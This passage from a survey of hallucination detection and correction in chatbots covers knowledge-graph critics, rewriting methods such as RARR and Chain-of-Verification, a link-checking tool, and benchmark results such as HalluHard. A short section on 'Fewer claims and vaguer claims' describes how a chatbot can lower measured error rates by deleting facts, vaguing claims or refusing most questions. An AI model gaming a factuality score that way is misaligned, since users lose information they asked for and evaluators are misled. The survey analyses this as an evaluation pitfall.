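Newer models make different mistakes. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write replies from OpenDialKG's conversations and facts, and annotators checked whether the evidence supported them. In the unsupported replies, 54% of the errors added an attribute to an entity, and only 5% introduced a new entity. For example, a reply might correctly name *The BFG* but add, without evidence, that it was Dahl's own favourite. Replacing an entity wouldn't fix that error, and a graph of authors and genres is unlikely to show whether the claim is true.

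A critic trained to spot wrong names is also less useful for such replies. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model on different sets of artificial errors and tested it on GPT-4's replies. Its F1 was 0.762 when it was trained on errors made by rewriting GPT-4's own replies, but 0.625 when it was trained on Das and colleagues' errors, two thirds of which introduced new entities. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a developer would need to examine the current chatbot's mistakes before training a critic for it.

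Later systems can change more than a single name. In *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2024) use key entities from the source to refine the whole reply. In *KG-Guard* (2026), a graph-based detector lists the doubtful entities, and the language model then revises its own answer.

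## Other ways to check and rewrite a draft

Neural Path Hunter can replace a wrong name, but can't correct a date, delete a claim or search outside the subgraph around the conversation. Later methods choose among several drafts, rewrite whole replies or check each claim separately.

### Choosing among several drafts

Ji and colleagues' RHO uses a knowledge graph both before and after the model writes. The generator is BART, which receives the relevant triples as text along with the conversation. When the conversation mentions an entity or relation from the subgraph, RHO adds two vectors to the usual vector $\mathbf{w}$ for that word:

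$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}}=\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{w}_{\text{local}}+\mathbf{w}_{\text{global}}$$

The local vector represents a single entity or relation in the graph. The global vector combines all the triples in the subgraph and gives the most weight to those relevant to the word. For "X-Men 2", the triple that names its director gets more weight than a triple about the director's other films.

BART then writes several candidate replies. A second model reads each candidate along with the conversation and moves through the graph one link at a time, giving every possible next link a probability. A candidate's score is the probability that the model follows the supplied facts, which in this example lead from *X-Men 2* to its director, Bryan Singer, and then to his *Superman Returns*. If the model gives the two correct links probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the candidate scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A candidate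 that names Patrick Stewart as the director should make the first link less likely and so score lower.

Annotators judged whether the triples and the conversation supported each reply. FeQA measures the same thing automatically.

| System | Faithful replies | FeQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter | 72.7% | 40.8 |
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 75.0% | 42.4 |
| RHO without re-ranking | 80.7% | 46.0 |
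| RHO | 81.7% | 48.0 |

The paper's main figure, a 33% reduction in hallucination, compares RHO with the GPT-2 system. Compared with the BART system, the reduction is 27%, so part of the 33% comes from a better generator. Re-ranking added only one point in the human ratings, which could be due to chance. It can't help when every candidate is wrong, and in these tests it relied on triples that a person had picked for the conversation. Some RHO replies also left out supplied facts or didn't follow naturally from the user's last message.

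### Rewriting the reply around its source

Jang and colleagues' REM works with passages instead of triples. It first scores the draft from 0 to 1 with DAE, a model that tests whether the source supports the grammatical links in a sentence, such as that between a verb and its subject. If the score is below 0.5, a version of BART rewrites the draft. This rewriter was trained jointly to label the names in the source and to produce a human reply from the source and a faulty draft.

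On FoCus, a set of conversations about landmarks, rewriting raised the average DAE score from 0.60 to 0.83. The gain was smaller on CMU Document Grounded Conversations (0.26 to 0.40) and on Wizard of Wikipedia (0.84 to 0.87). These figures may overstate REM's benefit, because the same score is used both to select the drafts and to measure the result, but human raters also preferred the rewritten replies in most cases. The name-labelling task contributed very little, since the FoCus score still reached 0.82 without it.

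A higher score doesn't always mean that REM corrected the mistake. In one example, a draft named a film's director, but the source sentence covered only the awards he had won. The rewritten reply was faithful because it listed the awards instead, but it no longer told the user who directed the film. Rewritten replies also used less varied wording.

The rewriter can lower scores on conversations unlike those it was trained on. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, it lowered the FoCus score to 0.03, whereas the version trained on FoCus reached 0.84. Jang and colleagues attribute the drop to the many unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. The FoCus version did well on both datasets, which fits that explanation.

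A large language model can follow the same procedure from a prompt. When ChatGPT revised its own Wizard of Wikipedia replies, the DAE score rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with a plain instruction and to 0.63 with an instruction to find the key entities first. In all these tests the rewriter received the right passage, which a live retriever may not find.

### Checking one claim at a time

A reply can contain both a true claim and a false one, so a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which claim to change. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, had a language model split a draft reply into claims and check each against Wikidata. In their example, a question about the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, ChatGPT's draft correctly named him as Nicolas Chopin but gave the wrong date.

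| Step | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Frédéric Chopin's father is Nicolas Chopin | Nicolas Chopin was born on 17 June 1771 |
| Lookup | (Frédéric Chopin, father, Nicolas Chopin) | (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, 15 April 1771) |
| Verdict | Supported | Contradicted |
| Rewrite | Keep | Change the date to 15 April 1771 |

During lookup, the model lists the important entities in the claims, the system fetches the triples around them, and the model picks the relevant ones. The question mentions only Frédéric, so a search based on it might never reach his father's date of birth, but the draft gives the father's name.

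The extraction step must identify the person "he" refers to in the draft. If it picks Frédéric, the checker will compare the date with the composer's birthday and may replace the father's birthday with his son's. Guan and colleagues found that pronouns caused extraction errors, but most failures occurred when the model chose entities and triples. The model found about 60% of the entities it should have looked up, and fewer than half of the entities it chose were correct. It often chose common words such as "films", which brought in many useless triples.

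The system can repeat the whole process. In one example, it had to name the region whose capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. The draft gave Moscow as the city and the Central Federal District as the region. The first round changed the city to Rome but kept the region, so Rome appeared as the capital of a Russian district. The second round changed the region to Lazio.

Guan and colleagues also tested running the same lookup on the entities in the question, before the model wrote anything. The F1 scores in the table compare the model's answers with the correct ones, so they measure whether the answers are correct rather than whether evidence supports them.

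| Question set | Model | Step-by-step answer, no lookup | Lookup before answering | Draft, then lookup and rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Question | ChatGPT | 11.8 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| Simple Question | text-davinci-003 | 46.7 | 62.0 | 57.6 |
| Mintaka | ChatGPT | 59.3 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| Mintaka | text-davinci-003 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 60.2 |
| HotpotQA | ChatGPT | 34.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-003 | 40.5 | 31.9 | 47.2 |

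On Simple Question, where each question needs only one fact, an early lookup did about as well as checking the draft, or better. Checking the draft did better on the two harder sets, but on Mintaka the step-by-step answer already had most of that advantage before any lookup. Each set had only 50 questions, so one question can move a score by two points. Both models are also now very old.

### Finding evidence on the web

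A graph lacks many of the facts users ask about. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) searches the web instead. A language model writes questions that cover every part of the draft, and the system searches for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract. If the model finds that the draft disagrees with an extract, it makes the smallest edit that removes the disagreement. The system rejects very large edits. The user receives the revised text with up to five extracts as evidence.

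The study also measured whether the edit kept the original meaning, because an editor could get a perfect score for support by replacing the reply with a web page. The table covers conversational replies from LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. EFEC is an editor trained on Wikipedia.

| Editor | Sentences supported before | Sentences supported after | Replies that kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
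| EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 39.7% |
| LaMDA's own revision step | 16.0% | 27.1% | 21.3% |
| RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

RARR doubled the share of supported sentences and almost always kept the meaning, but more than 70% of the sentences still lacked support. Some of these, such as "I agree", didn't need any. Others were hallucinations that remained because RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence. EFEC reached a higher share of supported sentences, partly by cutting replies to one sentence. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) reran RARR on drafts from newer models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and RARR's edits raised support scores by at most 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1.

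RARR's search results depend on how it phrases the query. One draft included the claim that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching for that sentence returned an article that repeated the claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that ranked South Carolina first. A neutral question is less likely to return only pages that agree with the draft, although the newer article isn't necessarily right.

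Irrelevant evidence can also make a correct reply wrong. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page advertising the show on MeTV, which airs reruns, and replaced NBC with MeTV as the original broadcaster.

In another case, RARR corrected a fact but not the conclusion that depended on it. The question was whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers on his hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that one hand was enough. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) addresses this problem by building a graph of reasoning steps from several attempts at the same question. When a check refutes a step, the model recomputes that step and those that depend on it, and keeps the rest. Unlike Sadi and colleagues' method, this doesn't rewrite everything after the first mistake, but it only works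 if the graph records the dependencies correctly.

### Having the model question its own draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), the model drafts a reply, writes questions that test the draft's facts, answers them, and revises the draft, all without an outside source. In one example, the draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model correctly answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

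Checking facts individually works because a model may recall a fact when asked about it directly but still get it wrong in a long list. When Llama 65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

The model should answer these questions without seeing the draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. For short biographies, an automatic checker looked up each fact and calculated the percentage that were supported. The original drafts scored 55.9. The score rose to 60.8 when the model could see the draft while checking, to 63.7 when it answered each question separately, and to 71.4 when it also compared each answer with the draft in a separate step. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to agree with any claim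 stated in the question.

The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the scores shows that the method removed about half of the unsupported facts, which fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and few of the supported ones, which fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8. On the lists, it removed a larger share of the correct content. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

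### Errors inside the checker

A checker that builds its own graph can introduce mistakes. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that a model had extracted for research reports and found faults in 2.4%. Some had no basis in the text, and others reversed cause and effect. The system corrects or deletes triples that later evidence contradicts, and only seven faulty triples affected a search before that happened. Missing facts are probably a bigger problem, given how many answer entities were absent from the graphs Han and colleagues tested.

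Checkers often turn triples into sentences so that a language model can judge them, and this step can change their meaning. In *OMNIA* (2026), a model given a simple instruction changed the meaning of 38 out of 500 triples. Instructing the model to convert each triple as it stood, true or not, eliminated these changes. Without that instruction, a model might correct a false claim before it reaches the checker, which would then approve a reply that still contains the false claim.

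*Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) corrects the graph before the model answers from it. The model repeatedly picks one triple and either checks it against retrieved text or adds related ones. *SAFE* (2026) checks reasoning over several passages. It creates examples with known faults by replacing one correct step with an error of a chosen type. As with Neural Path Hunter's critic, these inserted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

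### Checking whether cited pages exist

Citations are easier to check than claims, because a program can test whether a link works. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 23,269 links from ten systems that could search the web. When a link didn't work, they looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They counted the page as real but now offline if they found a copy, and counted the link as fabricated if they didn't.

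| System | Links that didn't work | Fabricated links |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The fabrication rate ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the ten systems, so access to search doesn't ensure that a link comes from the search results. Four OpenAI models had no links to pages that had gone offline, so all their failed links were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that blocked their program. But the archive is incomplete, so they may also have counted some real pages as fabricated.

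They then gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same kind of test, so the models could check their links and replace bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 questions from experts in many fields, the share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true remaining rates are probably somewhat higher than these figures. The study also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely fabricated, perhaps because that count includes links the model proposed and later replaced. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add about two percentage points to GPT-5.1's rate.

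A model also has to act on the tool's results. The small GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links still didn't work.

urlhealth detects one kind of reference failure, a link to a page that doesn't exist. It can't detect a content-grounding failure, because a working page may not support the claim. Replacing a broken link with a working but irrelevant one could even make an unsupported claim look more credible.

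### Cost and delay

Checking a draft can take much longer than writing it. Suppose RARR writes six questions about a reply and finds two errors. After the draft, it makes 11 model calls, with three to write the questions, six to compare the draft with the evidence and two to edit. It also runs six searches and reads up to five pages for each. The comparisons have to run one after another because each edit changes the text that the next comparison uses. At one second per call, checking would take about nine seconds plus the searches, even if the three question-writing calls ran at the same time. Rewriting the query before a single search adds only one call.

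Chain-of-Verification can answer its questions in parallel, so checking more facts adds little delay, but it does require more model calls. For ten facts, the most accurate version makes one call to plan the questions, ten to answer them, ten to compare the answers with the draft and one to revise it. With urlhealth, Claude needed about four rounds of correction on average, GPT-5.1 two and a half, and Gemini one and a half. A chatbot that normally displays its reply word by word must either hold back the text until these checks finish or change sentences that the user has already read.

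Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, in *GraphEval*, observe that existing checks often require too much computation for practical use. A system can save time by checking only drafts with a low score, as REM does, or only words the model generated with low confidence, though the second option misses mistakes made with high confidence. Some errors also take less computation to prevent. If a chatbot may cite only pages that its search returned, a program can compare each link with that list without calling a model.

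When evidence is missing, searching more before drafting usually helps more than checking afterwards, because an editor can't supply a fact it doesn't have. Checking afterwards makes more sense when the evidence is good but the model strays from it, or when the draft includes names that weren't in the question. Self-RAG, described earlier, combines the two by judging whether the evidence supports its text as it writes.

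### When correction adds nothing

If a chatbot says a library closes at eight because the library's page lists an old closing time, a checker that reads the same page will approve the answer, and the user will still arrive two hours after it closes.

A model that checks a draft without consulting a source has a similar weakness. If it has learned the wrong birthday for Nicolas Chopin, it will probably give the same date when it checks its draft. Using a different model may not help if both learned the mistake from the same websites. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a search-based system did better than their own on very rare facts, for which a model's knowledge is least reliable.

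Such a check can even make replies worse, because checkers also change correct claims. Suppose 10 of every 100 claims are wrong, and a checker with an independent source corrects six of them but introduces errors into two of the 90 correct ones. That leaves six wrong claims. If the checker shares the source that caused all 10 errors, it corrects none of them and may still introduce two more, which leaves 12.

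Repeating the check doesn't solve this. When Guan and colleagues ran several rounds, their graph-based system made most of its corrections in the first round. Results for CRITIC, a similar method that searches the web, tended to get worse with more rounds, because each search could return different pages and lead it to undo a correct edit.

A second source helps only if its facts come from somewhere else. Wikidata takes some of its data from Wikipedia, so it may contain the same error as a reply based on a Wikipedia article. For the library's closing time, the most useful check would be a recent notice from the library.

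## Measuring whether unsupported content has fallen

Developers can test whether adding retrieval or an editor to a chatbot helps by running the old and new versions on the same conversations and comparing how much of each version's output lacks support. People can score the output, as in the 2021 ratings of retrieval systems, but this is slow. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two annotators needed about ten hours to check ten replies about research papers. Most studies therefore rely on automatic measures, each of which misses some errors.

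### Counting shared words

Knowledge F1, the main automatic measure in Shuster and colleagues' experiments, compares a reply with the text that a person consulted at the same point in the conversation. If the reply has $r$ words, the source text has $s$ words and they share $m$, then

$$\text{Knowledge F1}=\frac{2m}{r+s}$$

Suppose the person used the sentence "Presley released Heartbreak Hotel in January 1956", which has seven words. Three possible replies would score as follows.

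| Reply | Words | Shared words | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbreak Hotel came out in 1956 | 6 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Presley released Heartbreak Hotel in January 1965 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Presley bought Graceland in 1957 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 |

The second reply gives the wrong year but scores highest because it copies the most words. The third is true, and another retrieved passage might support it, but it scores lowest because the person chose a different fact. A rise in Knowledge F1 shows that replies share more words with the text people used, which is only indirect evidence of fewer unsupported statements. The measure also can't score a live conversation, because nobody has recorded which text a person would have consulted.

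### Asking questions about the reply

FeQA, originally designed for summaries, tests individual facts. A program picks out names, dates and other noun phrases in the reply, and a language model writes a question for each, with that phrase as the answer. A second model answers the questions using only the source. The score is the average word overlap between its answers and the phrases from the reply.

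For the replies about "Heartbreak Hotel", one question might be "When did the song come out?" The source's answer is "January 1956". The first reply's answer, "1956", gets an F1 of 0.67, and the second reply's answer, "January 1965", gets 0.50. FeQA ranks the correct reply higher on this question but still gives the wrong date half credit because the month matches.

Because its questions are about noun phrases, FeQA can miss a wrong verb. If the reply is "Dahl illustrated *The BFG*" and the source lists him as its writer, the second model may still answer "*The BFG*" to the question "What did Dahl illustrate?" The measure can also penalise a correct reply that calls Presley "the King", since the two names share no words. In conversation, a reply such as "He wrote it in 1982" produces questions about "he" and "it" that nobody can answer without the earlier turns.

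### Trained detectors

A detector, such as Neural Path Hunter's critic, is a model that estimates whether the evidence supports a reply. To test a detector, researchers need replies in which people have already marked the errors.

The RAGTruth collection holds 17,790 replies that six models wrote when answering questions, summarising texts or describing structured data, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026). Annotators marked the exact words that the supplied material didn't support, whether or not those words were true. They also recorded whether each error contradicted the material or had no basis in it, and whether it was evident or subtle.

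Of the 5,767 replies to questions, 29.6% contained at least one error. The share ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. These are old models, but the range shows why a detector becomes less useful as chatbots improve. Suppose a detector catches 90% of replies with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag

$$0.9\times0.512+0.1\times0.488\approx0.51$$

or 51% of the Llama replies, which is almost exactly the true rate. By the same calculation, it would flag 13.5% of the GPT-4 replies, three times the true rate, because most of its flags would be false alarms. If a developer then halved GPT-4's true rate to 2.2%, the detector's figure would fall only from 13.5% to 11.8%.

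Shen tested a simple detector that turns each sentence of an answer and each retrieved passage into a vector, then links those that are similar enough. A sentence with no link to any passage counts as unsupported. Shen measured the detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen answer with an error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Using the share of linked sentences to score answers gave an AUROC of 0.589, and adding other measures of how the passages and sentences connect lowered it to 0.556.

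Similarity to the evidence is a poor measure of unsupported content because a false sentence can closely resemble the evidence. GPT-4's answer to a question about cleaning under a laptop keyboard contained unsupported content but received the highest possible score because its wording followed the passages. GPT-4's answers with errors scored higher on average than its faithful ones. This difference could be chance, since an error rate of 4.4% means that only about six of the 146 GPT-4 answers in the test set had errors.

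When Shen reversed the score for the GPT and Mistral models after seeing the results, the AUROC for all models together rose to 0.669. But within each group of models, the score had done little better than guessing. The higher figure probably comes from separating models that hallucinate often from models that rarely do, which wouldn't help a developer find one chatbot's errors.

Detectors trained to compare a claim with a passage do better than plain similarity measures. According to the overview *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, MiniCheck, a 2024 detector with 770 million parameters trained on artificial examples, matched GPT-4 at checking facts for about a four-hundredth of the cost. Vectara, a retrieval software company, has used its own detector to rank language models since 2023. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues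 describe this ranking and the limits of current detectors. Their alternative, FaithJudge, gives a language model examples of errors marked by people and asks it to judge new replies.

### One set of replies, three rates

Many newer tests judge a reply one claim at a time, as Guan and colleagues' correction method does. RefChecker, a 2024 method, writes the claims as triples and separates contradicted claims from claims the evidence doesn't settle. *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?* reports that RefChecker beats coarser methods by 4 to 9 points.

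The judge's verdicts still have to become a rate, and there is more than one way to calculate it. Here are four invented replies.

| Reply | Claims | Unsupported claims | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| B | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Three of the 25 claims lack support, so the rate per claim is 12%. Three of the four replies contain an unsupported claim, so the rate per reply is 75%. Averaging the last column gives 30%. All three figures are correct, so a study reporting 12% and one reporting 75% might be describing equally reliable chatbots.

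The rate per reply also depends on length. If each claim has probability $p$ of lacking support, independently of the others, a reply with $n$ claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has probability $p=0.02$ of being unsupported, the chance that a reply contains at least one unsupported claim is 2% for a reply with one claim and 18% for a reply with ten. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the second figure.

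The choice of rate can change the size of a reported improvement. OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to check its models' replies to prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* gives the results from OpenAI's system card, the document it published about the new model. GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reduction of 47%. The share of replies with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a reduction of 34%. Both rates measure factual errors, so they don't show how often a reply went beyond its evidence.

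### Fewer claims and vaguer claims

A chatbot can lower either rate by stating less. Suppose a good answer needs ten facts, and a draft contains eight of them plus two unsupported claims. The draft's rate per claim is 20%. A cautious editor deletes the two unsupported claims and four of the supported ones. The rate falls to zero, but the user now gets four of the ten facts instead of eight.

Making claims vaguer has a similar effect. A source that gives January 1956 fully supports "Presley released Heartbreak Hotel in the 1950s", but that claim doesn't help a user who asked for the year. A test has to measure both how many of the needed facts the reply contains and how many of its claims are supported to detect both problems. The list of needed facts must be specific, or a vague claim could count as covering one of them.

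Refusals need to be counted separately. If the judge excludes them, a chatbot that refuses most questions can get an excellent score on the few it answers. If the judge counts them as fully supported, refusing becomes the safest way to improve the score.

### When the critic grades its own corrections

An editor removes the errors that its critic detects, so measuring the result with the same critic will overstate the improvement.

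Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the critic flags 120 of them with no false alarms. The editor corrects all 120. When the critic checks the new replies, it misses the other 80 again and flags nothing. The unsupported rate measured by the critic has fallen from 12% to zero, while the true rate has fallen from 20% to 8%. If 30 of the corrections are themselves unsupported in ways the critic can't detect, the true rate is 11% and the measured rate is still zero.

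Selecting low-scoring drafts for editing can create an apparent gain even when the editing does nothing. Jang and colleagues' REM, for example, rewrites drafts with a low DAE score and then uses DAE to measure the improvement. Automatic scores contain random errors, so some of the selected drafts are better than their scores suggest. A new draft of the same quality would usually score higher even without correction.

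A separate judge avoids these problems if it doesn't share the critic's blind spots, but a judge trained on the same artificial errors probably would share them. People should also read a random sample of the replies the critic approved, because reading only the flagged ones can't reveal what it missed.

### HalluHard and its judge

Tests can also become too easy to show whether a new method helps. With web search, GPT-5-thinking correctly answered 95.1% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. About 3% of that set is faulty, so there is little room for improvement. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had hallucination rates of around 1% without search. Vectara replaced the data behind its ranking with a larger and harder set for similar reasons.

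Fan and colleagues built HalluHard from 950 opening questions that should stay difficult even with search. There are 250 questions each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier test of legal research tools. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. Experts reviewed all the questions. In each conversation, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in total. Every message to the chatbot includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

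For law, research and medicine, the judge first extracts cited claims. It then searches the web up to five times for each claim, stopping when it has enough evidence. After each search, it can open web pages and PDF files, and it selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It uses this text to decide whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

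In one example, a claim cites the real SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passes, but the content fails because SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time. The test measures whether the cited source supports the claim, so even a true claim counts as a hallucination if it gives the wrong page number.

HalluHard's judge reads whole documents because search results show only short extracts. Wei and colleagues' Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), which many studies use, relies on those extracts. It rejected a claim about how leptoquarks, a kind of hypothetical particle, affect a rare decay, because the extracts didn't mention the details. HalluHard's judge found those details in the full text of the cited review.

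Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies on research questions. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often three automatic judges agreed with the students' final verdicts.

| Comparison | Does the reference match? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
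| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge matched the students' verdicts on support most closely, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But its lead of three percentage points is about four claims, so a larger sample might change the order. In a later check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with 94% of the judge's verdicts on references and 86% of those on support. The annotator was reviewing the judge's existing verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement.

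The judge is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected one citation because the article ended on page 645 and the chatbot had written 644. It also accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited court opinion never stated. The two students disagreed for similar reasons. One wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words.

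Code rarely comes with citations, so a model with web search checks each coding reply as a whole for packages that don't exist, false installation commands and invented functions, such as `read_jsonl` in the data library pandas. A single such error fails the reply. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines per-claim rates from three fields with a per-reply rate from coding.

### What web search changed

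Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking on the questions with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims, except for coding, where it shows the percentage of hallucinated replies.

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
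| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The gains were largest in research and medicine, where both models had done worst without it. Search didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal cases or Opus with coding.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions in each field except coding and had the judge check five claims from each reply, for up to 1,500 claims per field. The coding rates are based on 600 replies. With samples of this size, the rises of 2.1 points in law and 3.3 points in coding could both be chance, so they don't show that search made the replies worse. The falls in research and medicine are far too large to be chance.

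GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate of 0.8% per claim in OpenAI's test and 38.2% on HalluHard, even with search. OpenAI used prompts like those of ordinary users and counted false claims. HalluHard uses specialised questions and counts every claim that the cited source doesn't fully support, including true ones. A developer should therefore choose the test whose questions and definition of an error best match the planned chatbot.

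Larger models hallucinated less within each family. Without search, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and it fell from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all of these models. Their successors may well do better on HalluHard, but this isn't certain, since GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' test.

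### Real sources that don't support the claim

For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported failed references and unsupported content separately. The judge counts content as unsupported whenever its reference fails, so subtracting the failed-reference rate from the unsupported-content rate gives the approximate share of claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it.

| Model | Reference fails | Content unsupported | Real source, no support |
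|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |

Search removed most of the reference failures for both models. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the share of all claims that cited a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. But more of its claims now had a valid reference, so the unsupported share among those claims fell from about 64% to 48%. For Opus, that share fell from about 74% to 24%.

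Fan and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to check details because they couldn't open PDFs from the search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude Opus cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Opus's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, though a researcher might prefer a citation to the original paper.

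A link checker such as urlhealth would catch some of the reference failures, but not the unsupported claims that cite a real paper.

### Errors over three turns

Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models relying on their own earlier mistakes, since the same wrong citations often reappeared. On research questions, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later.

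| Model, without search | Incorrect references in first turn | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 (9.4%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 (6.3%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

Repeated references probably explain only part of the rise. Opus repeated just ten, and a model can also build on an earlier false claim without citing the same source again. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the simulated user had instructions to ask something specific. Handa and Azad's tests, in which accuracy fell when a question arrived over several turns, avoided this problem by using the same facts in both versions.

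In coding, the rate of unsupported content fell over the conversation. The first message usually asked for something broad, such as a whole program, while later ones asked about a single function or a slow query, which gave the chatbot fewer opportunities to invent something. A test with only opening questions would therefore overstate a chatbot's reliability in three of the fields and understate it in coding.

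### More reasoning and more claims

Reasoning before replying reduced hallucination in some models. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had nearly the same average rate (76.8% and 75.8%).

The number of unsupported claims can grow even when their rate barely changes. Between low and high effort, Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims on legal cases fell from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Multiplying these figures gives about 547 unsupported claims at low effort and 651 at high effort. Its replies also cited 1,073 different sources at high effort, up from 734, so a user would have had more to check.

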